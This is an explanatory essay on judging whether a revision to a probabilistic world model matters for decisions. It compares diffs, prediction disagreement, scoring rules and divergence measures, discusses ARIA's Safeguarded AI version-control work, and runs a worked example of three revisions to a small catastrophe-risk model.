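# How to measure how much a change to a probabilistic model matters for decisions

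## What it means for a change to a probabilistic model to matter

A probabilistic model gives probabilities to things that may happen, such as rain tomorrow, a default on a loan, or a failure on a power grid. Users regularly revise these models as new data arrive or mistakes are found, and someone has to judge whether each revision is important enough to worry about before the revised model goes into use. That judgement is often informal, but several numbers could support it, most of them from decision analysis (the study of choice under uncertainty) and research on forecasting. Financial regulators face the same problem because they need rules for which changes to a bank's risk models require approval.

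A revision can look large by one measure and negligible by another. This problem is worst for outcomes that are very unlikely and very bad.

### Losses, actions and thresholds

The models discussed here are world models, which assign probabilities to outcomes in the world. Outcomes are defined so that exactly one of them will happen. An action is something the model's user can choose to do. If actions affect the probabilities of outcomes, the model needs a separate set of probabilities for each action. For example, a town's flood risk depends on whether its flood barrier is raised or lowered.

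Probabilities alone do not settle what to do. For that the user also needs a loss, a number for how bad an outcome is, given the action taken, with the cost of the action itself counted in. The expected loss of an action is the probability-weighted average of its losses:

expected loss of action a = sum over outcomes o of P(o given a) × loss(o, a)

The best action is the one with the lowest expected loss. The losses come from the user, not the model, so two people with the same model can have different best actions, and a change to the model that matters a great deal to one may be irrelevant to the other.

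In the simplest case, the decision is whether to take one precaution against one possible accident. Suppose the accident has probability p and costs L, and the precaution costs c and prevents the accident completely. The expected cost is p × L without the precaution and c with it. The two are equal when p = c/L. This is the decision threshold, the probability at which the best action switches from one option to the other. If the precaution costs 1 and the accident costs 1,000, the threshold is 0.001. When the precaution costs far less than the accident, the threshold is close to zero, and two probabilities that look nearly identical can fall on opposite sides of it.

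The old version and the new version are the model before and after the change under review. Neither is assumed to be correct, since revisions can make models worse. A change is material if a stated rule counts it as large enough to require review or approval before use. The size of the edit is the obvious first candidate for what the rule should measure, but the question is open.

### Why the size of an edit is a poor guide

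Version-control software such as Git compares two versions of a file with a diff, a list of the lines added, deleted or altered. If a precaution is worth taking only when the probability of an accident is above 0.001, then changing one digit in a model file, so that this probability goes from 0.0005 to 0.0015, reverses the decision. The diff shows one altered line, just as it would for a corrected spelling in a comment.

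Someone can also rename every variable in a model, reorder its equations and translate it into another modelling language without changing any of its probabilities. Owen Lynch (2023), in *Structured Version Control for Scientific Models*, argued that scientific models are especially prone to this because modellers can often reorder their parts without changing the meaning. For instance, the order in which a file lists the species in an ecosystem model doesn't affect the model's predictions, but a line-by-line comparison marks every reordering as a change.

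Git can misrepresent changes even to a plain table. *Structure-aware version control via observational bridge types* (2024), a Topos Institute post by the mathematician David Jaz Myers, describes two people editing the same spreadsheet-like text file. One adds a row at the bottom and the other adds a column at the end. Git treats the new row as a change to one line and the new column as a change to every line, and it reports a conflict over the new row. The edits really add one row and one column, and the editors only have to agree on a single cell.

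You can't tell from the length of a diff whether it will reverse a decision. The same is true in ordinary software, but there tests catch most of the problems that are hard to see in a diff. World models are harder to check because the events that matter most may be too rare to test against.

### Version control for world models

In AI safety, the problem came up in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme funded by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan, set out in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), was to let an AI system run something like a power grid only after a proof checker had confirmed that the probability of harm stays under a limit in an agreed mathematical model of the system's surroundings. One sample specification sets a limit of 0.0001 on the probability that the system harms somebody who would have been unharmed had it done nothing.

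Such a proof is only as good as the world model behind it, and Dalrymple expected that model to keep changing. Several AI systems would propose patches, drawing on scientific papers, data and conversations with experts, and humans would audit every patch.

A limit of this kind makes the reviewers' difficulty plain. A patch that moves the probability of harm from 0.00009 to 0.00011 breaks the specification. A patch that moves it from 0.000001 to 0.00001 is a tenfold increase and breaks nothing. (The limit plays the part of a decision threshold, though here people set it directly instead of deriving it from losses.)

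ARIA's documents from that spring show how little there was to build on. Its *Compositional World Modelling TA1.1 Theory Programme Discussion Report* (2024) says that existing schemes for describing digital twins, which are running computer models of physical systems, could not adequately express or version-control probabilistic models. In its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), ARIA asked for a form of version control in which a small change to one component would lead to only small changes in the whole system's model and in the proofs about it. ARIA also wanted a future modelling language to be able to state and verify various relations between models. These included exact simulation, which would certify that a rewrite had not changed a model's behaviour, and approximation within a "bounded behavioural distance". This distance would quantify how differently two models behave, but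 not whether anyone should act differently as a result.

A few weeks later, Quinn Dougherty (2024) made the question explicit on a public mailing list. In *version controlling worldmodels in safeguarded AI*, posted on 28 May, Dougherty asked why Git and lockfiles would not be enough. A lockfile records the exact version of every component that a piece of software depends on, so that anyone can rebuild the same software later. Dougherty thought a good lockfile system might be sufficient, but raised two doubts.

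Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which builds forecasting tools, raised the case of a world model that takes in live data, such as a continuous feed of the inflation rate. Its predictions change from hour to hour without any edit to the model's text, which is a third way for text to mislead. Unless somebody saves the state of the feed, nobody can say which inflation rate produced a given forecast.

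The other doubt, Dougherty's own, was that there might be no natural notion of a diff for world models. Dougherty suggested that Squiggle, a small programming language for writing estimates with their uncertainty, could bridge an ordinary Git diff and something more numerical, and asked, "What are some ideas for quantitative diffs?"

Lynch, who worked at the Topos Institute, replied the same day. Lynch agreed that line diffs of a model need not be meaningful and said a better diff would list the entities and laws created or deleted. Lynch also wanted to version individual parts of a model as well as whole files. The next day Dougherty considered comparing syntax trees, which seemed conceptually straightforward. A syntax tree is the nested structure that a computer extracts from a program's text, ignoring spacing and layout. By 7 June Dougherty had found more existing tools for comparing these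 trees than expected, but still considered quantitative diffs "a much larger question mark".

Dalrymple suggested a richer structural comparison that evening. It stores a model as an ACSet, which is essentially a small database whose tables refer to one another. The diff between two versions consists of their overlap and a record of what to delete from the old version and what to add to reach the new one. It can also include notes on the intended rewrite. Dalrymple granted that this was "still syntactic in some deeper way". Dalrymple pointed to e-graphs, data structures that group equivalent expressions together, as a way to recognise that two differently written expressions mean the same thing, but did not expect the programme to need anything that sophisticated when merging versions. The thread ended without anyone proposing the number Dougherty had asked for.

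The omission is understandable, because the others were working on a different problem, which was how to let people combine edits without breaking the model. Comparing structure is the right approach to that problem, and it also avoids many false alarms. Lynch's (2023) workshop talk for ARIA, *Structured Version Control via Combinatorial Data Structures*, had required that relabelling a model's parts not change its interpretation, and a comparison built on that principle will ignore much harmless rewriting.

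Myers's proposal goes further by deriving the possible changes to a file from the file's declared type. Suppose a file pairs data with a rule for displaying them as text, and its author has declared that the text may not change. Then only changes to the data that leave the text the same are allowed. If a model's predictions could take the place of the displayed text, the same method would certify that a rewrite of the model is harmless.

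None of this helps with small but dangerous edits. Changing 0.0005 to 0.0015 alters one line of text, one leaf of the syntax tree, and one attribute in Dalrymple's database. Describing the edit's location in the model more precisely doesn't reveal its effects. To find those, somebody has to run both versions and compare their outputs.

The programme has changed since. ARIA's second call, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), invited bids to build a distributed version-control system for world models and safety specifications, based on principles from database theory. In November 2025 ARIA dropped the strand that would have trained specialised AI systems. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that mainstream models were likely to acquire many of the needed abilities anyway. The programme turned to widening its modelling and proof tools.

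Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, set out the current thesis in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. It takes the same structural approach to version control as the 2024 exchange. Merges should operate on structured objects rather than text, and when two edits conflict, the system should identify the constraint they violate. Ammann also wants tools that direct human attention "to where it's most needed", because fleets of AI agents will produce far more material than people can read. The thesis does not include a measure of how much a change matters.

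Naming the constraint a patch violates is more useful than listing the lines it alters. If reviewers have written down a limit on the probability of harm, and the system checks it, they will notice a patch that breaks the limit, whatever its length. But the check only gives a yes or no answer. A patch that raises the probability from far below the limit to just below it would pass, and so would one that reverses a decision no constraint covers. Reviewers with a thousand patches and time for fifty need some way to rank them. Work on distances between models continues, and ARIA's *Funded projects* lists *Monoidal Coalgebraic Metrics*, led by Filippo Bonchi at the University of Pisa, as active. A distance of that sort could help rank patches, though it would still need a link to decisions.

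### The candidate measures

Prediction disagreement is how far the two versions' probabilities differ on a stated set of questions. A divergence is a single number for how different two probability distributions are, computed without specifying a decision. The best known is KL divergence, the average log ratio of the two versions' probabilities. Regret is the extra expected loss, calculated with the new version's probabilities, from keeping the action that was best under the old one. Value of information is how much expected loss would fall if the user could resolve a stated uncertainty, such as which version is right, before acting. Forecasting researchers have a variant, the log-score value of information, which measures the expected gain in log score (a standard measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts) on a question, without specifying an action.

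Regret and value of information in its ordinary sense require specifying actions and losses. The other measures are much easier to compute because they do not require this, but for the same reason they do not show whether a change crosses a threshold at which the best action changes.

### Three revisions of one small model

The following example shows that these measures can give conflicting results. An operator has a model with three outcomes, which are a catastrophe, an ordinary fault, or neither. The old version assigns a probability of 0.0005 to the catastrophe, 0.30 to the fault and 0.6995 to neither. Three colleagues each propose a revision. Revision A raises the probability of the fault to 0.45. Revision B raises the probability of the catastrophe to 0.003, and Revision C lowers it to 0.00005. Each revision also adjusts the probability of "neither" so that the three probabilities still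 sum to one.

A catastrophe costs 1,000 and a fault costs 2. The operator can take a precaution that costs 1. It prevents catastrophes, so those cases end as "neither", and it doesn't change the probability of a fault. The probabilities above assume the operator doesn't take the precaution.

Under the old version, going without the precaution has an expected loss of 0.0005 × 1,000 + 0.30 × 2 = 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. Taking it costs 1 + 0.6 = 1.6. The operator should do without. The same sums for each revision give this:

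| Version | Catastrophe | Fault | Neither | Expected loss without precaution | Expected loss with precaution | Best action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old | 0.0005 | 0.30 | 0.6995 | 1.10 | 1.60 | No precaution |
| Revision A | 0.0005 | 0.45 | 0.5495 | 1.40 | 1.90 | No precaution |
| Revision B | 0.003 | 0.30 | 0.697 | 3.60 | 1.60 | Precaution |
| Revision C | 0.00005 | 0.30 | 0.69995 | 0.65 | 1.60 | No precaution |

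Only revision B changes the best action. The loss from faults appears in both columns of expected loss and cancels, so the precaution is worth taking only if 1,000 times the probability of catastrophe exceeds 1, which means a probability above 0.001. The old version puts that probability at 0.0005, below the threshold, and B raises it to 0.003, above the threshold. Revision C moves it further below. Revision A leaves it unchanged, and no value for the fault, however high, could justify the precaution.

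A text comparison cannot separate the three revisions, since each changes two numbers in the file. Two simple calculations on the probabilities do separate them, but both give the wrong order, because neither puts B first. Ranked by the amount of probability moved, A comes first with 0.15, followed by B with 0.0025 and C with 0.00045. Ranked by the factor by which the revised outcome's probability changes, C comes first with a tenfold cut, followed by B with a sixfold rise and A with a 1.5-fold rise.

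However, B's importance is specific to this decision. If a catastrophe cost 10,000, the threshold would be 0.0001. The operator would then take the precaution under both the old version and B, and C would be the revision that reverses the choice. If the operator could also prevent faults at a cost of 0.8, the threshold for that choice would be 0.4, and A, which goes from 0.30 to 0.45, would cross it.

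## Putting both versions to the same questions

The operator's model has only three outcomes, and every version gives a probability to each, so the reviewer can compare versions by subtracting probabilities. Versions of larger models are rarely this easy to compare. A revised model may define an outcome more narrowly, extend a month further ahead or cover another region. Its numbers will then differ from the old ones even if the two versions are consistent. The reviewer therefore needs a list of questions that mean the same thing in both versions and that the reviewer can answer from either version.

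### Writing the questions

Each question should define the outcome and state the deadline, the population and the action being considered. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide to a forecasting tool, gives the example of whether the driverless-taxi company Waymo will expand to London. "Expand" could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and these may come months apart. If the old version gives 0.8 to the press release and the new one gives 0.3 to the paying passenger, the two versions may not disagree. Similarly, the operator's 0.0005 could be a probability per day or per year, and for one site or for fifty.

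The assumed action is the easiest of these to overlook. American doctors estimate a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years using the Pooled Cohort Equations of 2013 or their 2023 replacement, PREVENT. They use the estimate to decide whether to prescribe statins, which lower cholesterol. In *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*, Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues (2025) followed 193,885 patients who were not taking statins at the start. Nearly half of them later filled at least one statin prescription.

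Among patients whose risk PREVENT put between 7.5% and 10%, 8.1% had a heart attack or stroke, close to the average prediction of 8.6%. But among those in the group who never took statins, the figure was 13.5%. The older equations showed the opposite pattern. In the same risk band they predicted 8.7% on average, against 4.5% observed overall and 8.3% among the untreated. PREVENT looks accurate as a forecast of what happens under ordinary care, and the older equations look accurate as a forecast of what happens without the drug, which is what a doctor deciding whether to prescribe it needs to know. (The untreated group is not a clean test, because a patient who has an early heart attack has had less time to start on statins.)

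Epidemic modellers handle this by writing down their assumptions first. In nearly every round of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, several teams projected cases, hospitalisations and deaths under the same four scenarios, which might combine high or low vaccine uptake with a more or less transmissible variant. A projection can then miss because the scenario didn't happen or because the model was wrong. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin et al., 2023) isolates the second kind of error by scoring the models only on weeks when a scenario had stayed close to reality, which were 31% of the total. Likewise, a forecast that assumes the operator skips the precaution can't be tested on days when the operator takes it.

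### When the variables change

If a new version splits "fault" into "minor fault" at 0.22 and "major fault" at 0.08, the reviewer can simply add the two probabilities and compare the total, 0.30, with the old probability of "fault". The user may still need to assign a separate loss to each, since a major fault is presumably worse than a minor one.

If the new version merges the catastrophe into a single outcome called "incident", with probability 0.3005, the reviewer can compare the total but can't recover the catastrophe's share of it. Using the old version's proportions would assume that the share hasn't changed, which is what the reviewer is trying to check. This is reason enough to scrutinize any merger that absorbs a catastrophic outcome.

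When the new version adds a variable, the reviewer can average over it. Suppose the new version includes storms, which occur on 2% of days, and gives the catastrophe a probability of 0.02 on stormy days and 0.0001 on others. The average is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0001, or about 0.0005, so the two versions agree when the weather is unknown. But an operator who sees the forecast before deciding would face a probability of 0.02 on stormy days, far above the threshold of 0.001. The questions should therefore assume what the user will know when deciding.

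Sometimes the old and new states don't nest. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considered an artificial agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor and discovers that the corridor has five cells, not four. De Blanc's program searched for probabilistic maps between the two sets of cells that let each model reproduce the other's predictions of movements and sensor readings as closely as possible. The best map it found matched the ends to the ends, which preserved the agent's goal, and assigned the new middle cell to each of the two old middle cells with a probability of about one half. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it was computationally intractable for large models.

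What a translation can guarantee is also limited, because two models can make identical predictions about everything observable and still use different hidden variables. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which the owner of one model can be sure that its hidden variable is a function of the other model's hidden variables, whatever those are. The observable parts must be independent of one another once the variable is known, and each part alone must be enough to determine it. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium roughly qualifies, since any sizeable portion of the gas reveals it. An engineer's "grid stress index" probably doesn't qualify, so it is safer to compare the two versions' predictions of whether a power line will fail than their values for the index.

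### Separating a revision from simulation noise

Many world models can't output a probability directly. The user runs a simulation many times and counts how often the event occurs, so part of any difference between two versions' counts is due to chance. In 1,000 runs, the old version of the operator's model yields 0.5 catastrophes on average and revision B yields 3. That is too few to tell them apart reliably, because about 13% of the time revision B would show no more catastrophes than the old version. In 10,000 runs the averages are 5 and 30, and revision B will almost always show more.

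For rare events, the typical relative error in an estimated probability is about one divided by the square root of the expected number of events. Estimating the old version's catastrophe probability of 0.0005 to within about 10% therefore takes 200,000 runs, enough to expect 100 catastrophes.

Reviewers can often save runs by giving both versions the same random draws, a technique called common random numbers. Suppose each run draws a number between 0 and 1, and a catastrophe happens if the number is below 0.0005 under the old version or below 0.003 under revision B. When the versions share the draw, every run with a catastrophe under the old version also has one under B, and B has an extra one whenever the number falls between the two limits. B can never come out looking safer by luck. In general, for results X and Y from the two versions:

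variance of (X − Y) = variance of X + variance of Y − 2 × covariance of X and Y

Using the same random draws for both versions usually makes the covariance positive, which reduces the noise in the difference compared with independent runs, where the covariance is zero. Sharing draws cuts the number of runs needed by a factor of about 1.4 for revision B, and by a factor of about 11 for a smaller revision, from 0.0005 to 0.0006.

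Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, found the same pattern in a simulation with deaths from bleeding after childbirth set at 1 per 1,000 births. Matching the draws cut the number of runs needed for a given precision 38-fold when a preventive treatment reached 10% of women, but only 3-fold when it reached 90%. In their separate model of HIV prevention, continuing a circumcision programme appeared to cause infections in many runs without matching. Matching the draws eliminated nearly all of these cases.

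Starting both simulations from the same random seed is usually not enough. A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers, but not what each number is used for. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, give the example of a simulated vaccine that prevents one person's infection. The program no longer needs a random incubation time for that person, so the next person receives the number that would have set it, and every later event gets a different number too. They fix this by computing each draw from the seed and a label for the event, such as "infection, person 2", so that skipping one event doesn't change the draws for the others.

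The modeller still has to decide which events count as the same in both versions. If a different nurse sees a patient at the same appointment, the modeller could keep the same draw because the appointment is the same, or use a new one because the pair of people is different. Buffalo and colleagues regard this choice as a modelling assumption that can't be automated. They also suggest checking the draws by adding a placebo that uses extra random draws but has no effect. If the results change, the draws are no longer matched to the same events.

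### Three measures of disagreement

Once the questions match and the noise is small, the reviewer can summarise how far the answers differ. The simplest summary is the mean absolute difference, which is the average size of the gap between the two probabilities across the questions. A change from 0.50 to 0.51 counts the same as a change from 0.001 to 0.011.

The difference in log odds puts more weight on changes near zero and one. The log odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), and the reviewer averages the absolute change in this quantity. For small probabilities, the change in log odds is almost the logarithm of the factor by which the probability has changed.

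The third measure is the share of cases that the two versions classify differently, either by placing them on opposite sides of a cut-off or by assigning the highest probability to different outcomes.

Here are the first two measures for the operator's model on two questions, whether a fault will occur and whether a catastrophe will occur, both assuming no precaution:

| Revision | Fault: absolute difference | Fault: log odds | Catastrophe: absolute difference | Catastrophe: log odds | Mean absolute difference | Mean log-odds difference |
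| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.32 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.0025 | 1.79 | 0.00125 | 0.90 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.00045 | 2.30 | 0.000225 | 1.15 |

As in the earlier comparison of amounts and factors, A ranks first by absolute difference and C ranks first by log odds. Log odds are very sensitive to any change in a tiny probability, including changes that no user would care about. For example, a move from one in a billion to one in a million adds 6.9 to the log odds.

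The averages also depend on which questions the reviewer asks. Suppose the model covers nine sites, each with its own fault question and the same probabilities as above, plus the one catastrophe question. The mean log-odds difference is now 0.58 for A and 0.18 for B, so A has the larger average change on both measures, although neither revision has changed. Adding questions that a revision doesn't affect shrinks its average. It helps to settle the list of questions before seeing the new version's answers, and to report the largest change as well as the mean.

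Whether a revision flips an answer depends on the cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.5, none of the three revisions flips the answer to either question, but at 0.001 on the catastrophe question, only B does.

Replacing one set of heart-risk equations with the other can change many people's risk categories with almost no change in overall accuracy. *PREVENT vs PCE thresholds for coronary artery calcium referral* (2026) reports that the two sets were about equally good at identifying Brazilian adults with calcium deposits in their coronary arteries, scoring 0.78 and 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet with the same category limits, they put 30% of people in different risk categories.

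A net figure can hide flips as well. A 2026 American guideline adopted PREVENT and lowered the risk threshold for recommending statins from 7.5% to 5%. *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* (Murphy, Hershey and colleagues, 2026) applied the old and new rules to 6,098 people. The number recommended statins fell by only 291, but 506 people lost a recommendation and 215 gained one.

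The new threshold seems to have offset much of the change in the model. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility* found that swapping the equations cut eligibility by 78.2% among 36,430 primary-care patients who weren't on statins. The figures come from different groups of patients, so they aren't directly comparable. A reviewer who receives a new model and a new threshold together should still test each separately.

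### Churn between machine-learning models

Machine-learning researchers call such flips prediction churn. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, measured how much churn comes from retraining alone. On each of nine chemistry benchmarks, they trained a small neural network ten times, each time on a different random resample of the same training data. Two such networks differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but they labeled 8.0% to 21.8% of the test cases differently. Averaging five networks trained on different resamples cut churn by 40–54%.

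Those figures suggest that reviewers could use the flip rate from retraining alone as a baseline. If a revision flips 15% of cases, and retraining the old version also flips 15%, the revision may have had no effect. Prastalo and Jablonka also found that a single extra retraining helps to locate unstable cases. When they ranked cases by how much the extra model's outputs differed from the original's, the top 30% contained 58–100% of the flips.

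Models trained on identical data can still disagree, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 medical-imaging models in groups of 50, varying only the random starting values of the final layer within each group. In the main experiments, statistical tests found that only two of 1,000 models differed in accuracy from the best model in their group. But the share of images on which a group was not unanimous ranged from 1.2%, for one group classifying blood cells, to 50%, for one classifying breast ultrasounds. Churn between any two of the models would be lower, because these figures count an image even if only one model in 50 disagrees.

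*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes earlier findings that such disagreement is strongest near decision boundaries. This is also a weakness of counting flips, which includes tiny changes that cross the cut-off but misses large ones that don't.

Language models add a further source of noise, because the same model can answer the same question differently. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked each of four small models 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times per question, and counted only changes too large for this variation to explain. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, but the newer model did reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, and the newer model did better on 15.3% of the questions and worse on 12.7%, although a further check found that chance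 could explain the number that became worse. For the Llama pair, asking each question only once would have missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it showed would have been noise.

A large disagreement between two versions does not show which one is wrong. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tried to predict "negative flips", cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. They tested whether measures of how much an update changed a model's behaviour predicted these flips better than the new model's confidence did. These measures helped most often on harder mathematics and on code, while confidence did best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. No measure was best for every update. The evidence on code is limited, because one of the two benchmarks had only 10 to 17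 negative flips per update.

### Scoring both versions on resolved questions

When the outcomes are known, the reviewer can check which version forecast them better. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability of "yes" and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and higher scores are better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) explains that both scores are strictly proper, which means that only the true probability achieves the best expected score.

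Some questions are harder than others, so it is best to score both versions on the same questions and analyze the difference in score on each one. *How to show a probabilistic model is better* (Chakraborty, Das and Lavoie, 2015) recommends testing these differences with a paired t-test, which concerns their mean, or a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which concerns their median. This doesn't require knowing the true probabilities, because the part of the expected score that comes from the world's unpredictability is the same for both versions and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

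Such tests can mislead when the events that matter are rare. On each day without a catastrophe, the old version's log score is 0.0025 higher than revision B's because it gave the catastrophe a lower probability. On a day with a catastrophe, B's score is 1.79 higher, enough to make up for about 715 days without one. If B is right, a catastrophe happens about once in 333 days, and B has the higher total score in the long run. But there is a 55% chance of no catastrophe in 200 days. The old version would then score higher every day, and a Wilcoxon test would show overwhelming evidence for it even though B is right.

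The Brier score can also rate a forecast of zero above a reasonable estimate of a small probability, as Jewson (2004) described in *The problem with the Brier score*. For an event with true probability p, a forecast of q scores (q − p)² worse on average than a forecast of p, and a forecast of zero scores p² worse. Zero therefore scores better than q whenever q is more than twice p. If the true probability is 0.001, for example, a forecast of zero scores better on average than a forecast of 0.0021. Under the log score, a forecast of zero scores minus infinity the first time the event happens. Jewson concluded that the Brier score can't be trusted to choose between forecasts. That goes too far for common events, but the objection is sound for catastrophes.

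Averaging over many questions is common and makes this worse. Prophet Arena, a forecasting benchmark for language models described in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), averages Brier scores across all its events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 100 questions, half about events with a 50% base rate and half about events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the others averages 0.125. A forecaster who knows nothing about the rare events but cuts the score on the 50% events from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.1, and so appears better.

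The same thing can happen to the operator. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.45 for the fault, as in revision A, and 0.003 for the catastrophe, as in revision B. Each revision is right on one question and keeps the old version's mistake on the other. On the Brier score, B's mistake about faults adds an average penalty of 0.15², or 0.0225, per case, while A's mistake about catastrophes adds 0.0025², which is 3,600 times smaller. On the log score, the ratio is only about 17. With enough data, either average would lead the reviewer to choose A, the version that would lead the operator to skip a precaution worth taking. Scoring the catastrophe question separately would favour B in the long run, though a few hundred cases could easily contain no catastrophe.

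## What divergence measures tell you

A divergence compares the two versions' probabilities for every outcome at once, so it doesn't depend on a list of questions. But the guarantees vary between divergences. Five common ones rank the operator's revisions in three different ways, and only one of the five puts revision B first.

### Five measures and their values

Total variation is the largest difference between the two versions' probabilities for any event, where an event can be one outcome or several. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences across outcomes. In revision A, the probability of the fault rises by 0.15 and that of "neither" falls by 0.15, so the total variation is 0.15, and no event's probability has changed by more than that. Some papers leave out the half, including *A Unifying Framework for Some Directed Distances in Statistics* (Broniatowski and Stummer, 2022),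 so published values can differ by a factor of two.

KL divergence is an average of log ratios:

KL(new relative to old) = sum over outcomes o of P_new(o) × ln(P_new(o) / P_old(o))

For revision B, the KL divergence is 0.003 × ln 6 + 0.30 × ln 1 + 0.697 × ln(0.697/0.6995), or 0.0054 + 0 − 0.0025, which is about 0.0029 nats. KL divergence is zero only when the versions are identical, and it has no upper limit. Swapping the two versions changes its value.

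Jensen-Shannon divergence removes that asymmetry. The reviewer averages the two versions' probabilities, computes the KL divergence of each version relative to the average, and takes the mean of the two results. Jensen-Shannon divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. It equals the information, in nats, that one observation gives on average about which version is right, if both were equally likely beforehand.

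Wasserstein distance also depends on how far apart the outcomes are. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where the work of moving probability is the amount moved times the distance. The operator can place each outcome at the loss it would cause without the precaution, with "neither" at 0, the fault at 2 and the catastrophe at 1,000. Revision A then moves a probability of 0.15 a distance of 2, giving a Wasserstein distance of 0.3, and revision B moves 0.0025 a distance of 1,000, giving 2.5. If every pair of outcomes were one unit apart, the Wasserstein distance would equal the total variation, as Beiglböck and Zona (2025) point out in *Pinsker's inequality for adapted total variation*.

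The Chan-Darwiche distance is the log of the largest ratio of new to old probability across the outcomes, minus the log of the smallest. For B the ratios are 6 for the catastrophe, 1 for the fault and 0.9964 for "neither", so the distance is ln 6 − ln 0.9964, or 1.80.

| Measure | Revision A | Revision B | Revision C | Largest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL, new relative to old | 0.050 | 0.0029 | 0.00034 | A |
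| KL, old relative to new | 0.047 | 0.0016 | 0.00070 | A |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.012 | 0.00050 | 0.00011 | A |
| Total variation | 0.15 | 0.0025 | 0.00045 | A |
| Chan-Darwiche | 0.65 | 1.80 | 2.30 | C |
| Wasserstein, on the loss scale | 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.45 | B |

KL divergence ranks the harmless revision A first because it weights each log ratio by the outcome's probability. The sixfold rise in the catastrophe's probability adds little because its weight is only 0.003. The Chan-Darwiche distance uses no weights, so it ranks the harmless revision C first because C cuts the catastrophe's probability tenfold. None of these measures shows whether a risk went up or down. Reversing C would raise the catastrophe's probability from 0.00005 back to 0.0005, yet give the same total variation, Jensen-Shannon, Chan-Darwiche and Wasserstein values as C.

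Wasserstein distance gets the order right here because the losses are built into its scale, but it takes no account of what the operator can do. If the catastrophe were a meteorite strike that no precaution could prevent, revision B would still score 2.5 and the operator would have no reason to act differently. (It is possible to build a divergence from the losses of one particular decision, and to interpret some standard divergences as averages over many decisions.)

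Merging outcomes can hide a change from nearly all of these measures. Broniatowski and Stummer list as one basic requirement for a divergence that merging outcomes never increases it, which is called the data-processing inequality. KL, Jensen-Shannon, total variation and the Chan-Darwiche distance all have this property, so computing any of them on a coarse list of outcomes gives a lower limit on its value for the full models. If both versions used the merged "incident" outcome described earlier, revision B would raise the probability of an incident only from 0.3005 to 0.303. B's KL divergence would fall from 0.0029 to 0.000015 and its Chan-Darwiche distance from 1.80 to 0.01, while total variation would stay at 0.0025.

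### KL divergence as a rate of evidence

KL divergence has a concrete meaning, though not one about decisions. Suppose an analyst keeps a running score for revision B against the old version, starting at 1. Each day the analyst multiplies the score by the ratio of B's probability for what happened to the old version's probability. A catastrophe multiplies the score by 6, a fault leaves it unchanged, and a day with neither multiplies it by 0.9964. If B is right, the logarithm of the score rises by an average of 0.0029 a day, which is the KL divergence of B relative to the old version.

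A score of 20 is a reasonable place to stop. If the old version is right, the chance that the score ever gets that high is at most 1 in 20. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove a limit on how fast any such test can be. If the new version is right and the observations are independent, a test with that error rate needs on average at least

ln(20) / KL(new relative to old)

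observations. Since ln 20 is about 3.0, that means about 60 days for revision A, 1,040 for B and 8,900 for C.

So the revision that matters most to the operator is much harder to confirm than the harmless revision A. If B is right, going without the precaution for 1,040 days will lead to about three catastrophes on average and raise the expected loss by 2 per day, or about 2,080 in total, compared with taking it. But taking the precaution prevents the events that would show whether B is right.

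A low KL divergence is therefore a poor guide to whether a revision is important. It does mean that waiting for outcomes is a slow way to check the revision, so the reviewer should look for other evidence. More detailed records can help, since splitting outcomes into finer categories can only raise KL divergence or leave it unchanged. Suppose there are ten near misses for every catastrophe, and B implies that near misses have also become six times as likely, rising from 0.005 to 0.03 per day. The KL divergence for near misses alone is about 0.029, ten times the figure for the original three outcomes, and the minimum average wait falls to about 103 days.

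### Direction and zero probabilities

KL(old relative to new) is the rate at which evidence accumulates against the revision if the old version is right. Direction hardly matters for A, whose divergence is 0.050 one way and 0.047 the other. It matters more for revisions to rare outcomes. B's divergence is nearly nine times C's under KL(new relative to old), but only 2.3 times C's under KL(old relative to new).

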